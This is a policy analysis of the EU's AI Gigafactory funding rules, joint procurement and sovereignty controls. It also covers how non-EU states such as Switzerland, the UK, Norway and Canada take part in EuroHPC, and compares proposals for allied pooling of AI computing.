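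EuroHPC estimates that a Gigafactory will need at least EUR 4 to 5 billion of investment, but the Union's 17% limit applies only to the computing part. If buildings and power supply account for EUR 1 billion of a EUR 4 billion project, the limit is EUR 510 million instead of EUR 680 million.

EuroHPC would own the Union-funded part of the equipment for at least five years. If the consortium then took over that part, it would repay the residual value in computing time. If the owners scrapped the equipment, the consortium would pay the cost of scrapping it.

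If an AI Factory grows into a Gigafactory, the public money it has already received counts towards the limit. In the EUR 4 billion example, a factory that had received EUR 200 million from the Union could get at most EUR 480 million more.

### Buying time instead of equipment

The regulation also lets the Union promise to buy computing time worth up to 17% of the same capital cost. EuroHPC chose this method for its 2026 call, so it will own none of the chips. Payments begin when a site opens and continue for five years.

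This is safer for taxpayers, who pay nothing if the site never opens, but harder on the consortium, which has to raise the whole EUR 4 billion in advance, although it can show its banks a signed public contract. Borrowing the EUR 1.36 billion public share at 6% interest would cost about EUR 82 million in the first year.

Buying time can also reduce the share of it that the public gets. In the example, a bidder that wants to recover its running costs as well as its investment must charge at least EUR 5.5 billion for five years of the whole site. The public's EUR 1.36 billion then buys 25% of the time instead of 34%. Charging for interest, the building and profit would reduce this share further. The Union and the states still receive time in proportion to what each spends, but the 17% now limits spending and no longer fixes a share of the machine.

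EuroHPC hopes that competition will keep prices down. Bidders must quote an hourly price for each type of chip, and evaluators adjust these prices for performance before comparing bids. When a site expands, its price per unit of performance cannot exceed the original one. This cap protects the public against increases, but computing usually gets cheaper every year, so a price that looked good in 2026 could be a poor one by 2030.

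EuroHPC is buying managed services as well as access to chips. At the medium-sized sites, half of the initial public time is for platforms on which developers train and adapt models, and half is for ready-made AI services, such as hosted models that a public office or small company can use without its own developers. At the large sites, 60% is for platforms and 40% for services. The services may be useful, but a ministry that wants a model to summarise documents doesn't need 75,000 chips in one place. Frontier training is the programme's main justification, yet these services make up as much as half of the first purchase.

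A public project that needs a very large block of chips may get one, because the consortium must try to provide a single, undivided allocation for exceptionally heavy work. If public authorities held 25% of the year's time, they could in principle use the whole site for three months. However, the consortium only has to make "best efforts", and the site's commercial customers will have their own contracts.

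### How EuroHPC and the states buy together

EuroHPC and the states that want Gigafactories sign a joint procurement agreement, and EuroHPC then runs one tender for all of them. Acting for itself and the states, it signs a framework contract with each winning consortium, followed by specific contracts for set amounts of computing time. Without this arrangement, a consortium might have to negotiate separately with EuroHPC and several ministries over the same computer.

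Eighteen member states have signed, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Governments must commit their money before the call opens, so bidders know how much they can count on. If the states offer more than the Union for a site, they can reduce their payments to match the Union's. They can also buy extra computing time, but must then follow the EU's state aid rules, which limit subsidies to companies.

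An accredited financial institution checks whether each bidder's business plan is viable, which EuroHPC's ordinary supercomputers never needed because governments covered their costs.

### Sites in several countries

One consortium can spread a Gigafactory over several member states if at least one site reaches full size and fast networks connect all the sites. A site with 75,000 H100-equivalents in one country and another with 50,000 in a second would together qualify as a large Gigafactory. The governments can also share the matching payment. In EuroHPC's example, one pays EUR 120 million and another pays EUR 80 million.

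The Union divides its funding between sites in proportion to their computing capacity. If a large project starts with 40,000 H100-equivalents in one country and 10,000 in another, the Union spends EUR 160 million of its initial EUR 200 million at the larger site and EUR 40 million at the smaller. If both sites reach full size, each gets half. Each host is accountable to the Union only for the money it has received, so a failure in one country does not make the other host liable for the full amount.

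Unlike LUMI, a multi-country Gigafactory gives each host its own hardware, which is easier to justify at home. It is less suited to training one very large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results and long distances slow that exchange. Separate sites work better for backup, serving users and smaller jobs.

### Foreign customers and changes of control

Each Gigafactory must have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site. The consortium manages the site but needs the body's approval in advance for:

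- access deals with organisations from outside the EU that might raise concerns about the Union's security, autonomy or strategic interests;
- major changes to the site's ownership, control or finances that affect public interests, including moving critical assets out of the Union;
- a significant change in the site's strategic purpose.

For example, the body could prevent an American company from gaining control of a Gigafactory by buying the firm that controls it, but it could not stop the consortium from replacing its chief engineer or signing up another German car maker.

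The rule on foreign access has a weakness, because the consortium that first judges whether a request raises concerns also earns money from the deal. EuroHPC asks the governance body to monitor regularly what types of users the site serves, which should help.

The rules treat hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, more generously than the official talk of sovereignty suggests. A Gigafactory's lead company must be established in the EU and under European control. But a hyperscaler can be an anchor customer, a customer that commits early to buying a large part of the capacity. It can run that part under its own arrangements, exempt from many of the site's sovereignty rules, although the consortium must still screen the final users.

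In March 2026 the German AI association, KI Bundesverband (2026), urged EuroHPC to exclude any consortium in which a non-European hyperscaler held a dominant position. The rule on the lead company meets this request only in part, because it keeps a hyperscaler from running the site but not from becoming its biggest customer. An operator that depends on one customer for half its income will find it hard to refuse that customer's demands.

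### Ten states that had not seen the drafts

All the member states voted for the 2026 regulation in a written procedure on 15 and 16 January. But France, Germany, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands, Sweden, Austria, Czechia, Denmark and Lithuania added a joint statement to the minutes. In the statement, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), they complained that they had to make binding commitments "within a matter of weeks" without having seen drafts of the procurement agreement, the call or the hosting agreement. They also wanted sites that met their own technical and security requirements and used their preferred financing terms.

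The complaint was reasonable, because a finance ministry cannot estimate the cost of a promise without knowing who is liable if a consortium fails or how long the payments will last. The ten states have roughly two thirds of the EU's population, so they could have blocked the regulation. Instead, they supported it and asked for time, but said their "full endorsement" in later stages would depend on clearer terms.

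The August deadline for using EU recovery money gave the Commission its own reason to hurry. The call opened on 30 July, more than six months after the statement. At least six of the ten (Czechia, Denmark, France, Germany, Spain and Sweden) signed the procurement agreement, judging by Agence Europe's list and Verdict's report.

### The 2026 call and the money behind it

The call is for up to seven Gigafactories in at least seven member states, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The EU had raised the number after strong interest in an earlier, non-binding round, as Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports. EuroHPC divided the call into two lots.

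| | Medium-sized sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at opening (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Initial Union payment per site | EUR 100 million | EUR 200 million |
| Possible further Union payment per site | Up to EUR 400 million | Up to EUR 800 million |
| Minimum computing power supply after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
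| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The EU presents the programme as worth EUR 30 billion, with EUR 10 billion from public funds and more than EUR 20 billion from private investors. Most of the public money has not been committed. The Union has committed EUR 1 billion from its current budget, which the states must at least match. The other EUR 4 billion from the Union depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which the EU has not yet adopted, and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC. The states' matching contributions for the expansion are also only indicative.

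A large site that cost EUR 4 billion could therefore count on only EUR 200 million of the Union's EUR 680 million when it signed its contract. A medium-sized site with the same cost could receive at most EUR 500 million from the Union, which is 12.5% of that cost.

A medium-sized site also needs only 25,000 H100-equivalents to open, hardly more than JUPITER has. If the next EU budget provided nothing, the programme could end up with four sites about as big as JUPITER and three that are less than twice its size. A consortium can build more at its own expense, but the public contract does not require it to expand without new money.

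The EUR 1 billion committed so far is also unlikely to transform public access to computing. Spread over five years, it is EUR 200 million a year. The Union already gets about 98 million GPU-hours a year from its half of JUPITER. To get more than that from all seven Gigafactories together, it would have to pay less than about EUR 2.04 per H100-equivalent hour. This comparison is a little unfair to the Gigafactories, because their prices include managed services and a share of the buildings.

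All bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives separate dates and explains that the states needed longer to complete their budget procedures and submit commitments for the medium-sized sites. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that states commit their money before the call opens, and it supports the ten states' complaint about the timetable.

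EuroHPC plans to select the winners in early 2027, so no consortium had won a contract by 5 December 2026. After signing, a winner has up to 18 months to open its site. It then provides five years of service, so a contract can last up to six and a half years. EuroHPC closes at the end of 2033, so any contract signed after June 2027 could outlast it.

### Who wants to build one

The clearest multi-country bid comes from northern Europe. Nokia, the Swedish telecoms company Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and the energy-storage company Skeleton formed a consortium in November, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026) reports that they plan to spread the capacity over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Three of these countries helped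 pay for LUMI, so their governments already have some experience of sharing a supercomputer.

Portugal's bid centres on the port of Sines, which has undersea cables and plenty of electricity. The national development bank is steering the bid. Up to EUR 200 million of public money would go towards buying computing time, with up to the same amount from EuroHPC. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) quotes the head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce as saying that German investors were interested but worried about bureaucracy.

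In Germany, the Düsseldorf cloud company Polarise (2026) announced in August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium. The construction company Hochtief leads another consortium, but Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* that Vodafone and the web-hosting company Ionos have left it. The news came on 4 December, a day after bidding for the large sites closed. According to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*, Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, set conditions for taking part because he thought the tender promised too little use of the site.

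### Will anyone use the capacity?

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe", according to Verdict. She argues that European developers will remain dependent on foreign computing unless somebody builds large sites in Europe before demand is certain.

Telekom's own data centre in Munich is the best evidence that European companies will pay for computing power. It opened in February 2026, and its first stage is already fully booked, with Siemens and Daimler Trucks among the customers, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. These customers pay, unlike the start-ups that use EuroHPC's machines. Telekom is spending almost EUR 250 million to double the centre's capacity to 20 megawatts.

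But seven Gigafactories would need at least 930 megawatts after expansion, more than 46 times as much as the enlarged Munich site, so a full centre in Munich doesn't prove that there is enough demand for all seven. Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, praised the Munich centre as an investment without state money. A Gigafactory probably needs state money because of its size. Telekom could build in Munich in small steps as customers arrived, while a Gigafactory has to find most of its customers within a few years.

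Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) doubts that Europeans will provide enough demand. EuroHPC asks bidders for evidence of customers but does not require these customers to be European. Open Future expects the companies able to fill such large sites to include the American cloud providers that the EU wants to depend on less. It also objects that building for a particular kind of demand steers European AI towards very large models, when smaller ones might suit many users better.

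EuroHPC replies, in effect, that big foreign customers are a stopgap, and it requires bidders to present a timetable for attracting more European users. Such a timetable is worth having, but a consortium with loans to repay will not turn away a hyperscaler to reserve chips for a European start-up that might want them in 2031.

### Private discipline and public subsidy

Private majority funding has a large advantage over the usual EuroHPC arrangement, because a consortium with EUR 2.64 billion of its own money at risk has a strong reason to open on time and find users. Given how slowly EuroHPC has spent its own money, some pressure from investors would be welcome. The doubts in Germany can count as evidence that this financial discipline works, since companies are refusing to build facilities they don't expect to fill. The doubts also suggest that the public guarantee is too small to settle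 the main commercial worry.

Most of the named bidders are established companies, which is unsurprising because few newcomers could raise the several billion euros that a site of this size requires. The EU would be subsidising these incumbents if EuroHPC paid more than the market rate for computing time, or if the time it bought went unused. Otherwise, EuroHPC is a large customer buying time for researchers and small companies.

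The chips are a harder problem because, as Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) points out, they will still come from America. EuroHPC expects each site to run a European software system within four years of opening, but only encourages European chips, and only from the expansion onwards. The regulation also lets EuroHPC negotiate processor framework contracts that all the consortia can use, which might lower the price. The risk of American export restrictions remains, as it did with MareNostrum 5. European ownership does protect against a different and perhaps more likely risk, that a foreign owner closes the site or demands its data.

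Small states have a separate reason to object, because the regulation requires each government to commit money for a site at home, and a country like Malta will never host 120 megawatts of computing. It would fit more easily into a consortium like LUMI's. EuroHPC has softened the rule by allowing several states to match the Union's payment jointly and by letting states without a site buy computing time from the winning bidders. A small state can therefore still get guaranteed access, but only at a price that the consortium and the larger buyers have already agreed.

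## What non-EU states can and cannot do

EuroHPC JU lists 39 Participating States, twelve of them outside the EU: Albania, Canada, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. These twelve can help pay for a supercomputer, receive a share of its computing time and vote on some EuroHPC decisions. They cannot host one, because every EuroHPC supercomputer must be located in an EU member state. They also have no vote on purchase plans or the choice of host.

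To become a member, a non-EU country must first be associated with Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme, an arrangement it negotiates with the EU and pays for. The Governing Board must then accept its application. The Council of the European Union also requires new members to contribute money or something of value, but it set no minimum.

### Five levels of participation

| Level | Pay for machines | Vote | Host | Bid for research money | Use machines |
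|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full member with programme association | Yes | On administration and in the first stage of research decisions | No | Yes, from the programmes it is associated with | Union share |
| Partner in a hosting consortium, which must also be a full member | Yes, for a particular machine | As above, and on that machine's tender, transfer or sale | No | As above | Union share and a national share |
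| Observer | No | No, but one delegate can attend and speak | No | Yes, if the programme's rules allow it | Union share, if associated |
| User only | No | No | No | Yes, if the programme's rules allow it | Union share, if associated |
| Outsider admitted by special decision | No | No | No | Not by this route | Only the time that the Board grants |

The right to compete for the Union share of newer machines depends on a country's association with an EU programme, not on its membership of EuroHPC. A government that only wants its scientists to be able to apply for time on JUPITER could therefore associate with the programme without joining EuroHPC. Membership adds votes and the right to join a hosting consortium, which is the only way for a non-EU state to get a guaranteed percentage of a EuroHPC supercomputer.

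Observers are countries that can take part in EuroHPC's EU-funded projects but have not joined the Joint Undertaking. An observer's delegate receives the Board's papers and can speak at its meetings, unless the Board decides otherwise in a particular case. This lets a country learn how EuroHPC works before committing money. Malta, an EU state, was an observer until it became a full member in May 2021, according to EuroHPC JU's *Malta becomes the newest participant in the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2021).

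In "duly justified" cases, the Board can also give computing time to a user in any other country or to an international organisation, taking account of the Union's interests. This might suit one team with an urgent project, but a government could hardly base a national research programme on it, because each grant depends on the Board's judgement.

### Norway pays through two channels

Norway was one of LUMI's original partners and is now helping to pay for LUMI-AI as well. Its contribution has risen from about EUR 4 million to EUR 20.4 million, roughly 6.7% of the states' half of the LUMI-AI programme. If all of that money counts towards its votes, Norway has about 3.3 of the 100 votes on what eventually happens to the machine.

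Norway also helps to fund the Union's half. The EUR 4.12 billion ceiling on the Union's contribution includes payments made under the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement, which brings Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein into the EU's single market. These payments help Norwegian researchers take part in European competitions, but Norway gets guaranteed computing time and extra votes only through its direct payments to a consortium.

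Norway's membership is also more secure than that of some other non-EU states. EuroHPC's 2021 statutes list Norway and Iceland alongside the EU members. They list Montenegro, North Macedonia, Switzerland and Turkey separately, and make their membership conditional on association with at least one of the three EU programmes that fund EuroHPC.

### How Switzerland lost its membership

Switzerland did not meet that condition, so it lost its place in EuroHPC when the new regulation took effect in 2021. It had been the eleventh country to sign the original supercomputing declaration, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Switzerland joins the European efforts to build the next generation of supercomputers*, and was among LUMI's first nine partners. But it was not associated with Horizon Europe from 2021 to 2024, according to *Participation of Switzerland in EU programmes and initiatives for research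 and innovation* (2025) by SERI, the Swiss government's secretariat for research. An old list of members in the European Commission's *High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* does not include Switzerland.

Switzerland lost its EuroHPC membership because it had no agreement with the EU on research programmes in general. It had not defaulted on LUMI, and the Board had not voted to expel it.

Switzerland kept its stake in LUMI. It was still a partner when the Netherlands joined as the eleventh, and LUMI lists Swiss representatives on both consortium committees.

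The Council also protected its votes. Under the 2021 statutes, a country keeps its votes on a EuroHPC machine if it meets three conditions:

- it was a member under the 2018 regulation;
- it contributed to buying or running that machine;
- it is no longer a member.

The clause does not name Switzerland, but Switzerland's situation matched it exactly. A former member can vote only on the machines it helped pay for, and the 2018 rules weight its votes by contribution. For example, a country that had paid a tenth of the states' half of LUMI's cost would keep 5 of the 100 votes on LUMI.

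Switzerland probably had little occasion to use these votes. EuroHPC had already bought LUMI, and Switzerland rejoined before the Board was likely to decide what to do with the machine next. The clause was still worth having, because nobody could have known in 2021 how long Switzerland would be absent.

Swiss researchers may also have lost less access than expected. Switzerland had been associated with Horizon 2020, the criterion for the first eight machines, so under the wording of the law its researchers could still apply for time on LUMI, Leonardo or MareNostrum 5. They had no such right to JUPITER, but it did not open until September 2025.

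Switzerland's exclusion from new consortia was more serious. Only Participating States can belong to a hosting consortium, so Switzerland was not eligible when EuroHPC chose Finland's bid for LUMI-AI in December 2024. This may explain its absence better than the price does. Finland could have invited Switzerland later, with the Commission's agreement, but by then Switzerland had a cheaper connection to Kajaani through its AI Factory Antenna. The Antenna, HEARTS, focuses on meteorology, according to GGBA's *Switzerland joins European AI Factory network with new “HEARTS” antenna* (2025).

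### What it cost Switzerland to return

Switzerland and the EU signed an agreement in Bern on 10 November 2025. It backdated Switzerland's association with Horizon Europe and Digital Europe to 1 January 2025, according to SERI's *Status update* (2025). The Swiss parliament had approved CHF 666 million in the summer for the country's 2025 contribution, according to *Parliament secures participation in EU research programs* (2025) by the business federation economiesuisse.

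That one-year sum is more than three times LUMI's whole budget. Most of it pays for other research, and Swiss institutions can win much of it back in grants, so it is not the price of EuroHPC membership. But a country that wants only shared supercomputers has to buy a much larger package. If its parliament rejects the package, or the EU refuses to negotiate, the country cannot join EuroHPC.

Even the package leaves gaps in Switzerland's access. The EU restricts some Horizon Europe calls in fields it considers strategic, and Switzerland had to wait for a separate check by the Commission. It gained full access to the 2026–2027 calls on AI and quantum technology on 12 December 2025, according to a later edition of SERI's *Status update* (2025). It still cannot bid for the cybersecurity and semiconductor parts of Digital Europe, which are open only to EU states and, to a limited extent, EEA countries,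 according to SERI's *Horizon package 2021–2027*. Norway therefore has a small advantage here too.

Switzerland again has a representative on EuroHPC's Governing Board. It was probably the 38th member to join, after Moldova, which became the 37th in late 2025, and before Canada, the 39th.

### What opened to the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom joined EuroHPC in May 2024, a few months after it became associated with Horizon Europe. Greenberg's *UK Joins European Super-Computing Scheme EuroHPC* explains that British researchers and companies could then bid for supercomputing research grants. Data Center Dynamics' *UK joins European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* reports that they also gained access to the supercomputers.

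The rule for grants is stricter than the one for computing time. A country's researchers can receive a grant for a project only if the country is associated with a programme connected to that project. The table applies both rules to a country that joins through Horizon Europe alone, as the UK did in 2024.

| Opportunity | Position for the UK |
|---|---|
| Research grants from Horizon Europe | Open, apart from any calls the EU restricts |
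| Grants from Digital Europe or the Connecting Europe Facility | Closed without a further association |
| Union share of JUPITER, DAEDALUS, Arrhenius and, later, Alice Recoque | Open |
| Union share of the first eight machines | Open on several of them, through the Brexit withdrawal agreement |
| A guaranteed national share | Only by paying into a hosting consortium |
| Hosting a machine or voting on the host | Closed |

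Horizon Europe provides about 40% of the Union's current funding ceiling for EuroHPC, so a member in the UK's position cannot bid for the other 60% or so. This restriction is less serious than it would otherwise be, because much of that money buys machines that British researchers can apply to use.

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary at the time, said that joining would give scientists and companies "even greater access" to systems "from Finland to Portugal", according to Innovation News Network. But EuroHPC's machines in those countries, LUMI and Deucalion, date from the 2018 regulation, so the right to apply for time on them does not come from membership. The stronger arguments for joining were the grants, a vote on how EuroHPC awards them, and the option of entering a consortium.

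The UK's contribution also works differently from Norway's. The EUR 91 million that the UK has added to EuroHPC's funds counts on the Union's side of the accounts, so it gives the UK no national share of any machine. The same sum would pay for about 15% of the LUMI-AI programme, although the comparison is not entirely fair because the British money supports research as well as access. A government should know that a contribution on the Union's side buys the right to compete for computing time, and that guaranteed hours cost extra.

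### Canada and the machine it is building

Canada became the 39th Participating State on 30 October 2026, at the EU–Canada summit in Montréal, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). It is the first member from across the Atlantic. Its researchers can use EuroHPC's computers and work with Europeans on projects in supercomputing, AI and quantum technology. McLauchlan's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (2026) reports that Canadian companies can also apply for time on JUPITER.

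This link covers sharing machines as well as research, but Canada would have to pay into a consortium to get a guaranteed share of a machine. Canada has no vote on where a machine is placed, unlike Malta, which has little more than a hundredth of Canada's population.

It is unclear how much of Canada's new access to EuroHPC computers required membership. Canada has been associated with Horizon Europe since 2024, though only with Pillar II, the part for large joint projects, according to EOC's *Canada joins Horizon Europe programme*. EuroHPC's regulation opens the newer machines to users in countries "associated" with Horizon Europe and does not distinguish between full and partial association. On a generous reading, Canadians could have applied two years earlier, but membership removes the doubt about their eligibility.

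Canada is also planning its own public AI supercomputer, under a programme worth 890 million Canadian dollars. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told McLauchlan that the government would be open to making the machine part of the European network. He expects to announce early in 2027 who will lead the project.

EuroHPC could connect a supercomputer outside the EU to its own machines, but it could not own any part of it. The 2021 regulation lets EuroHPC link its computers to others that Participating States offer voluntarily, and this wording covers Canada. The two schemes that the Council added in 2026 exclude Canada, because only an EU member state can request the EuroHPC seal for a national machine or use the new procedure for lending computing time to the Union share.

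Canada and EuroHPC would therefore need their own arrangement on who could use the Canadian machine and how to count the hours. They could start from the regulation's preamble, which states that access between the Union and its international partners should rest mainly on reciprocity. If Canadians won 3 million GPU-hours a year on European machines, for example, Canada could offer Europeans 3 million on its own, adjusted for any difference in GPU speed. Swapping computing time in this way would be much simpler than joint ownership, and neither side would have to pay the other.

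Such a network would still be small next to its American competitors. *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (Loupia, 2026) notes that Europe and Canada together do not match the giant data centres in the United States. This hardly matters to a Canadian university group that needs a thousand GPUs for a month.

### Japan's link is through research

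EuroHPC's relationship with Japan is looser. According to EuroHPC JU, it signed a letter of intent in June 2025 with RIKEN, the research institute that runs the Fugaku supercomputer, as part of a joint project called HANAMI. Such a letter normally commits neither side to provide computing time. Japan is not a Participating State, so it has no vote and cannot join a hosting consortium.

Japanese scientists can still join European-led projects on LUMI. The European project leader applies for the computing time, and the Japanese government pays nothing and has no claim to that time. This is probably the easiest route for scientists who already have European colleagues, and it needs no agreement between governments.

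### Agreements on AI Gigafactories

AI Gigafactories have separate rules for non-EU participants, because private companies will own and run most of each site. In January 2026 the Council of the European Union created the AI Gigafactory Cooperation Agreement, which EuroHPC can sign with a non-EU country. The agreement sets out when companies controlled from that country can join a Gigafactory consortium or use the sites.

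Without such an agreement, the Union must restrict or exclude a company from a country outside EuroHPC if the company's participation would harm the Union's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. A call for bids can allow the company to bid if its country poses no such risk, or if the company itself meets requirements for protecting security interests and classified information. The consortium's hosting agreement must apply the same conditions to users from outside the Union.

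These restrictions do not, "in principle", apply to companies established in a country that has signed a Cooperation Agreement or a similar agreement with the Union. The qualifier "in principle" leaves the Union some room to refuse a particular company.

The Council also defined the agreement in terms of companies *controlled* from the partner country, but worded the exemption to cover companies *established* there. If Japan signed such an agreement, an American-owned company incorporated in Tokyo could claim the exemption, even though the agreement was written for companies controlled from Japan. A careful negotiator would close this gap in the text of the agreement.

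The rules on European control and on sensitive access deals still apply to companies from a partner country. A Japanese company, for example, could invest in a Gigafactory or become a customer, but it could not lead the consortium, and the site's public governance body might have to approve its access.

Non-EU members of EuroHPC are better placed than other outsiders, because the call can admit their companies without a Cooperation Agreement. Their governments can also help match the Union's payment for a site. If Finland paid EUR 150 million towards a Finnish Gigafactory and Norway paid EUR 50 million, Norway would have a seat on the site's public governance body and 12.5 of the 100 votes on EuroHPC decisions about that body. Finland and the Commission, with the other 87.5 votes, could outvote it, and Norway would have no vote on which consortium wins.

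It is unclear whether any country had signed a Cooperation Agreement by December 2026. Canada, otherwise an obvious candidate, has less need of one because it is a full member. The agreements are more useful to countries such as Japan, whose companies might want to invest in or rent part of a European site while their governments stay out of EuroHPC.

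## What would carry over to a wider group of allies

A country outside the EU can join EuroHPC only on terms the EU sets. Since early 2025, several groups of researchers have proposed wider arrangements in which democracies, or "middle powers" that have no leading AI developer, would pool computing power as founding members. None of these plans has been implemented, but some borrow directly from EuroHPC.

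### Who proposes what

The proposal most similar to EuroHPC comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes a public laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. The AI laboratory would need EUR 30 to 35 billion over its first three years, including about EUR 25 billion for data centres.

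They recommend a joint undertaking because a treaty organisation would take too long to set up, and they note that EuroHPC was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. For almost two years after that, however, EuroHPC worked under the Commission's control. Membership is a bigger difficulty. They want the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, as equal partners, but EuroHPC's non-EU members cannot host a machine or vote on where it goes. The Council could write more generous rules for a new body, but it could also change them later without asking the non-EU members.

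They also treat EuroHPC's recruitment problems as a warning, but incorrectly write that it accepted restrictive hiring conditions voluntarily. The Council of the European Union applied the EU's staff rules to EuroHPC by law. A laboratory that wanted to match AI companies' salaries would need different rules in its founding regulation.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes that mid-sized economies start by pooling the machines they already have or plan. The countries would share pre-training, the first and most general stage of training a model, so that each did not have to repeat it. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. They think the mid-sized economies' combined capacity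 could probably produce a frontier model in the next few years, but that keeping up afterwards would take much more money.

A far more expensive plan followed in June 2026, days after the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model. Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that a coalition would have to spend about USD 500 billion over four years to build its own frontier developer. Leicht does not expect governments to do this and invites sceptical readers to take the essay as a demonstration that it would never work. The figure is a rough guess, and no government has budgeted for it.

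In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) want the United States in the group. They leave most of the construction to companies and ask governments to speed up permits and grid connections and cooperate on supply chains.

| Proposal | Members | Money | Machines | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | EU and EEA states, UK, Switzerland, Canada | EUR 30–35 billion over three years, from the EU, states and companies | Hubs in member countries, which might finance their own | Board of states, with votes partly by payment |
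| Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized economies outside the US and China | Pooled national resources | Existing and planned machines | A multinational partnership |
| Leicht | EU, Canada and Australia at first | About USD 500 billion over four years, mostly from treasuries | New sites in several countries, plus public and rented machines | Company-style leadership, with a senior official from each government as liaison |
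| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Democracies, including the US | Mostly private investment | Commercial data centres | National governments with coordinated policies |

*‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (Research Professional News, 2025) quotes Kimmo Koski, whose company CSC runs LUMI, warning the EU against "reinventing the wheel" when it already has EuroHPC. Koski has an obvious interest in building on EuroHPC, but a group of allies could reuse much of it without joining.

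### What a contract can do

The easiest part to copy is giving partners computing time in proportion to what they pay. This requires a clause that fixes each partner's percentage and a method of counting hours. LUMI's separate national allocation is nearly as easy, because it requires software and staff but no shared law.

EuroHPC's regulation leaves the states in a consortium to write their own internal agreement, so allies outside the EU could write the same kind. They could also copy most of the hosting agreement, including the acceptance test, the promised quality of service and the yearly audit. An accounting firm could do the audit, and a partner could station an engineer at the computing centre.

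Ownership would be harder to carry over because the allies would have no body like EuroHPC to own the machine. They could set up a joint company, but it would be subject to the law of the country where they registered it, and its only large asset would be on the host's territory.

### What the EU supplies

The Union pays up to half the cost of a high-end machine, whoever hosts it. Allies could replace the Union's contribution with a common fund into which each paid a fixed percentage of its national income. They could also require members to commit for at least seven years, as CERN does according to Petropoulos and colleagues. But the fund would contain only the members' own money, so paying into it would not bring in outside money the way paying for a EuroHPC machine brings in money from the Union's budget.

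The allies would also lose the half of the computing time that researchers can win even if their governments did not help pay for the machine. Each ally could instead set aside a tenth of its hours for an open competition, but a government would soon want those hours back if its own researchers were waiting to use the machine.

EuroHPC's population-weighted votes work because the EU has 27 members of very different sizes. In a group of Japan, Canada, Australia and Norway, Japan would have more than 60% of the population, so it could block any choice of host under EuroHPC's 65% rule. The allies could instead require approval from three of the four members that together provide at least 60% of the money. Any member that paid more than 40% would then have a veto, and the biggest payer will often be the host.

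The allies could appoint one member as lead buyer and let it run the procurement under its national law. This would be quick because its officials would know the rules, but a partner that suspected it of favouring a domestic supplier would have to complain to that country's officials and courts. Many likely allies have signed the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which bars discrimination against one another's suppliers, but it covers only the buyers that each country lists and makes an exception for national security. The partners should therefore insist on a vote on both the specifications and the winning bid.

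Finally, a wider group of allies would lack a court, so they would probably use arbitration, in which a panel chosen by both sides makes a binding award. A case could well take two years, a large part of a supercomputer's useful life, and a state can often prevent a foreign creditor from seizing its property. The loss would be limited, though, because EuroHPC's guaranteed access to the EU court does not cover disputes between the states in a consortium.

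### Four allies buy a EUR 2 billion machine

Suppose four allies, A, B, C and D, buy a machine with 30,000 GPUs and run it in A for five years. It costs EUR 1.5 billion to buy and EUR 100 million a year to run, so the total cost is EUR 2 billion. If maintenance takes 5% of the time, the machine provides about 250 million GPU-hours a year, at EUR 1.60 each.

| Ally | Purchase (EUR million) | Running costs per year (EUR million) | Total over five years (EUR million) | Votes | GPU-hours per year |
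|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (host) | 600 | 40 | 800 | 40 | 100 million |
| B | 450 | 30 | 600 | 30 | 75 million |
| C | 300 | 20 | 400 | 20 | 50 million |
| D | 150 | 10 | 200 | 10 | 25 million |
| Total | 1,500 | 100 | 2,000 | 100 | 250 million |

If the allies copy EuroHPC's threshold of 75 votes, A and B can each block any decision. Together they have only 70 votes, so they also need C or D to pass anything. C therefore has no more influence than D, although C pays twice as much.

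A threshold of 60 works better. A can pass a decision with either B or C, and B, C and D can pass one without A, so no member has a veto. A should also have no vote on whether it has kept its promises as host. B, C and D would then hold the 60 remaining votes, and B could reach a majority with either C or D.

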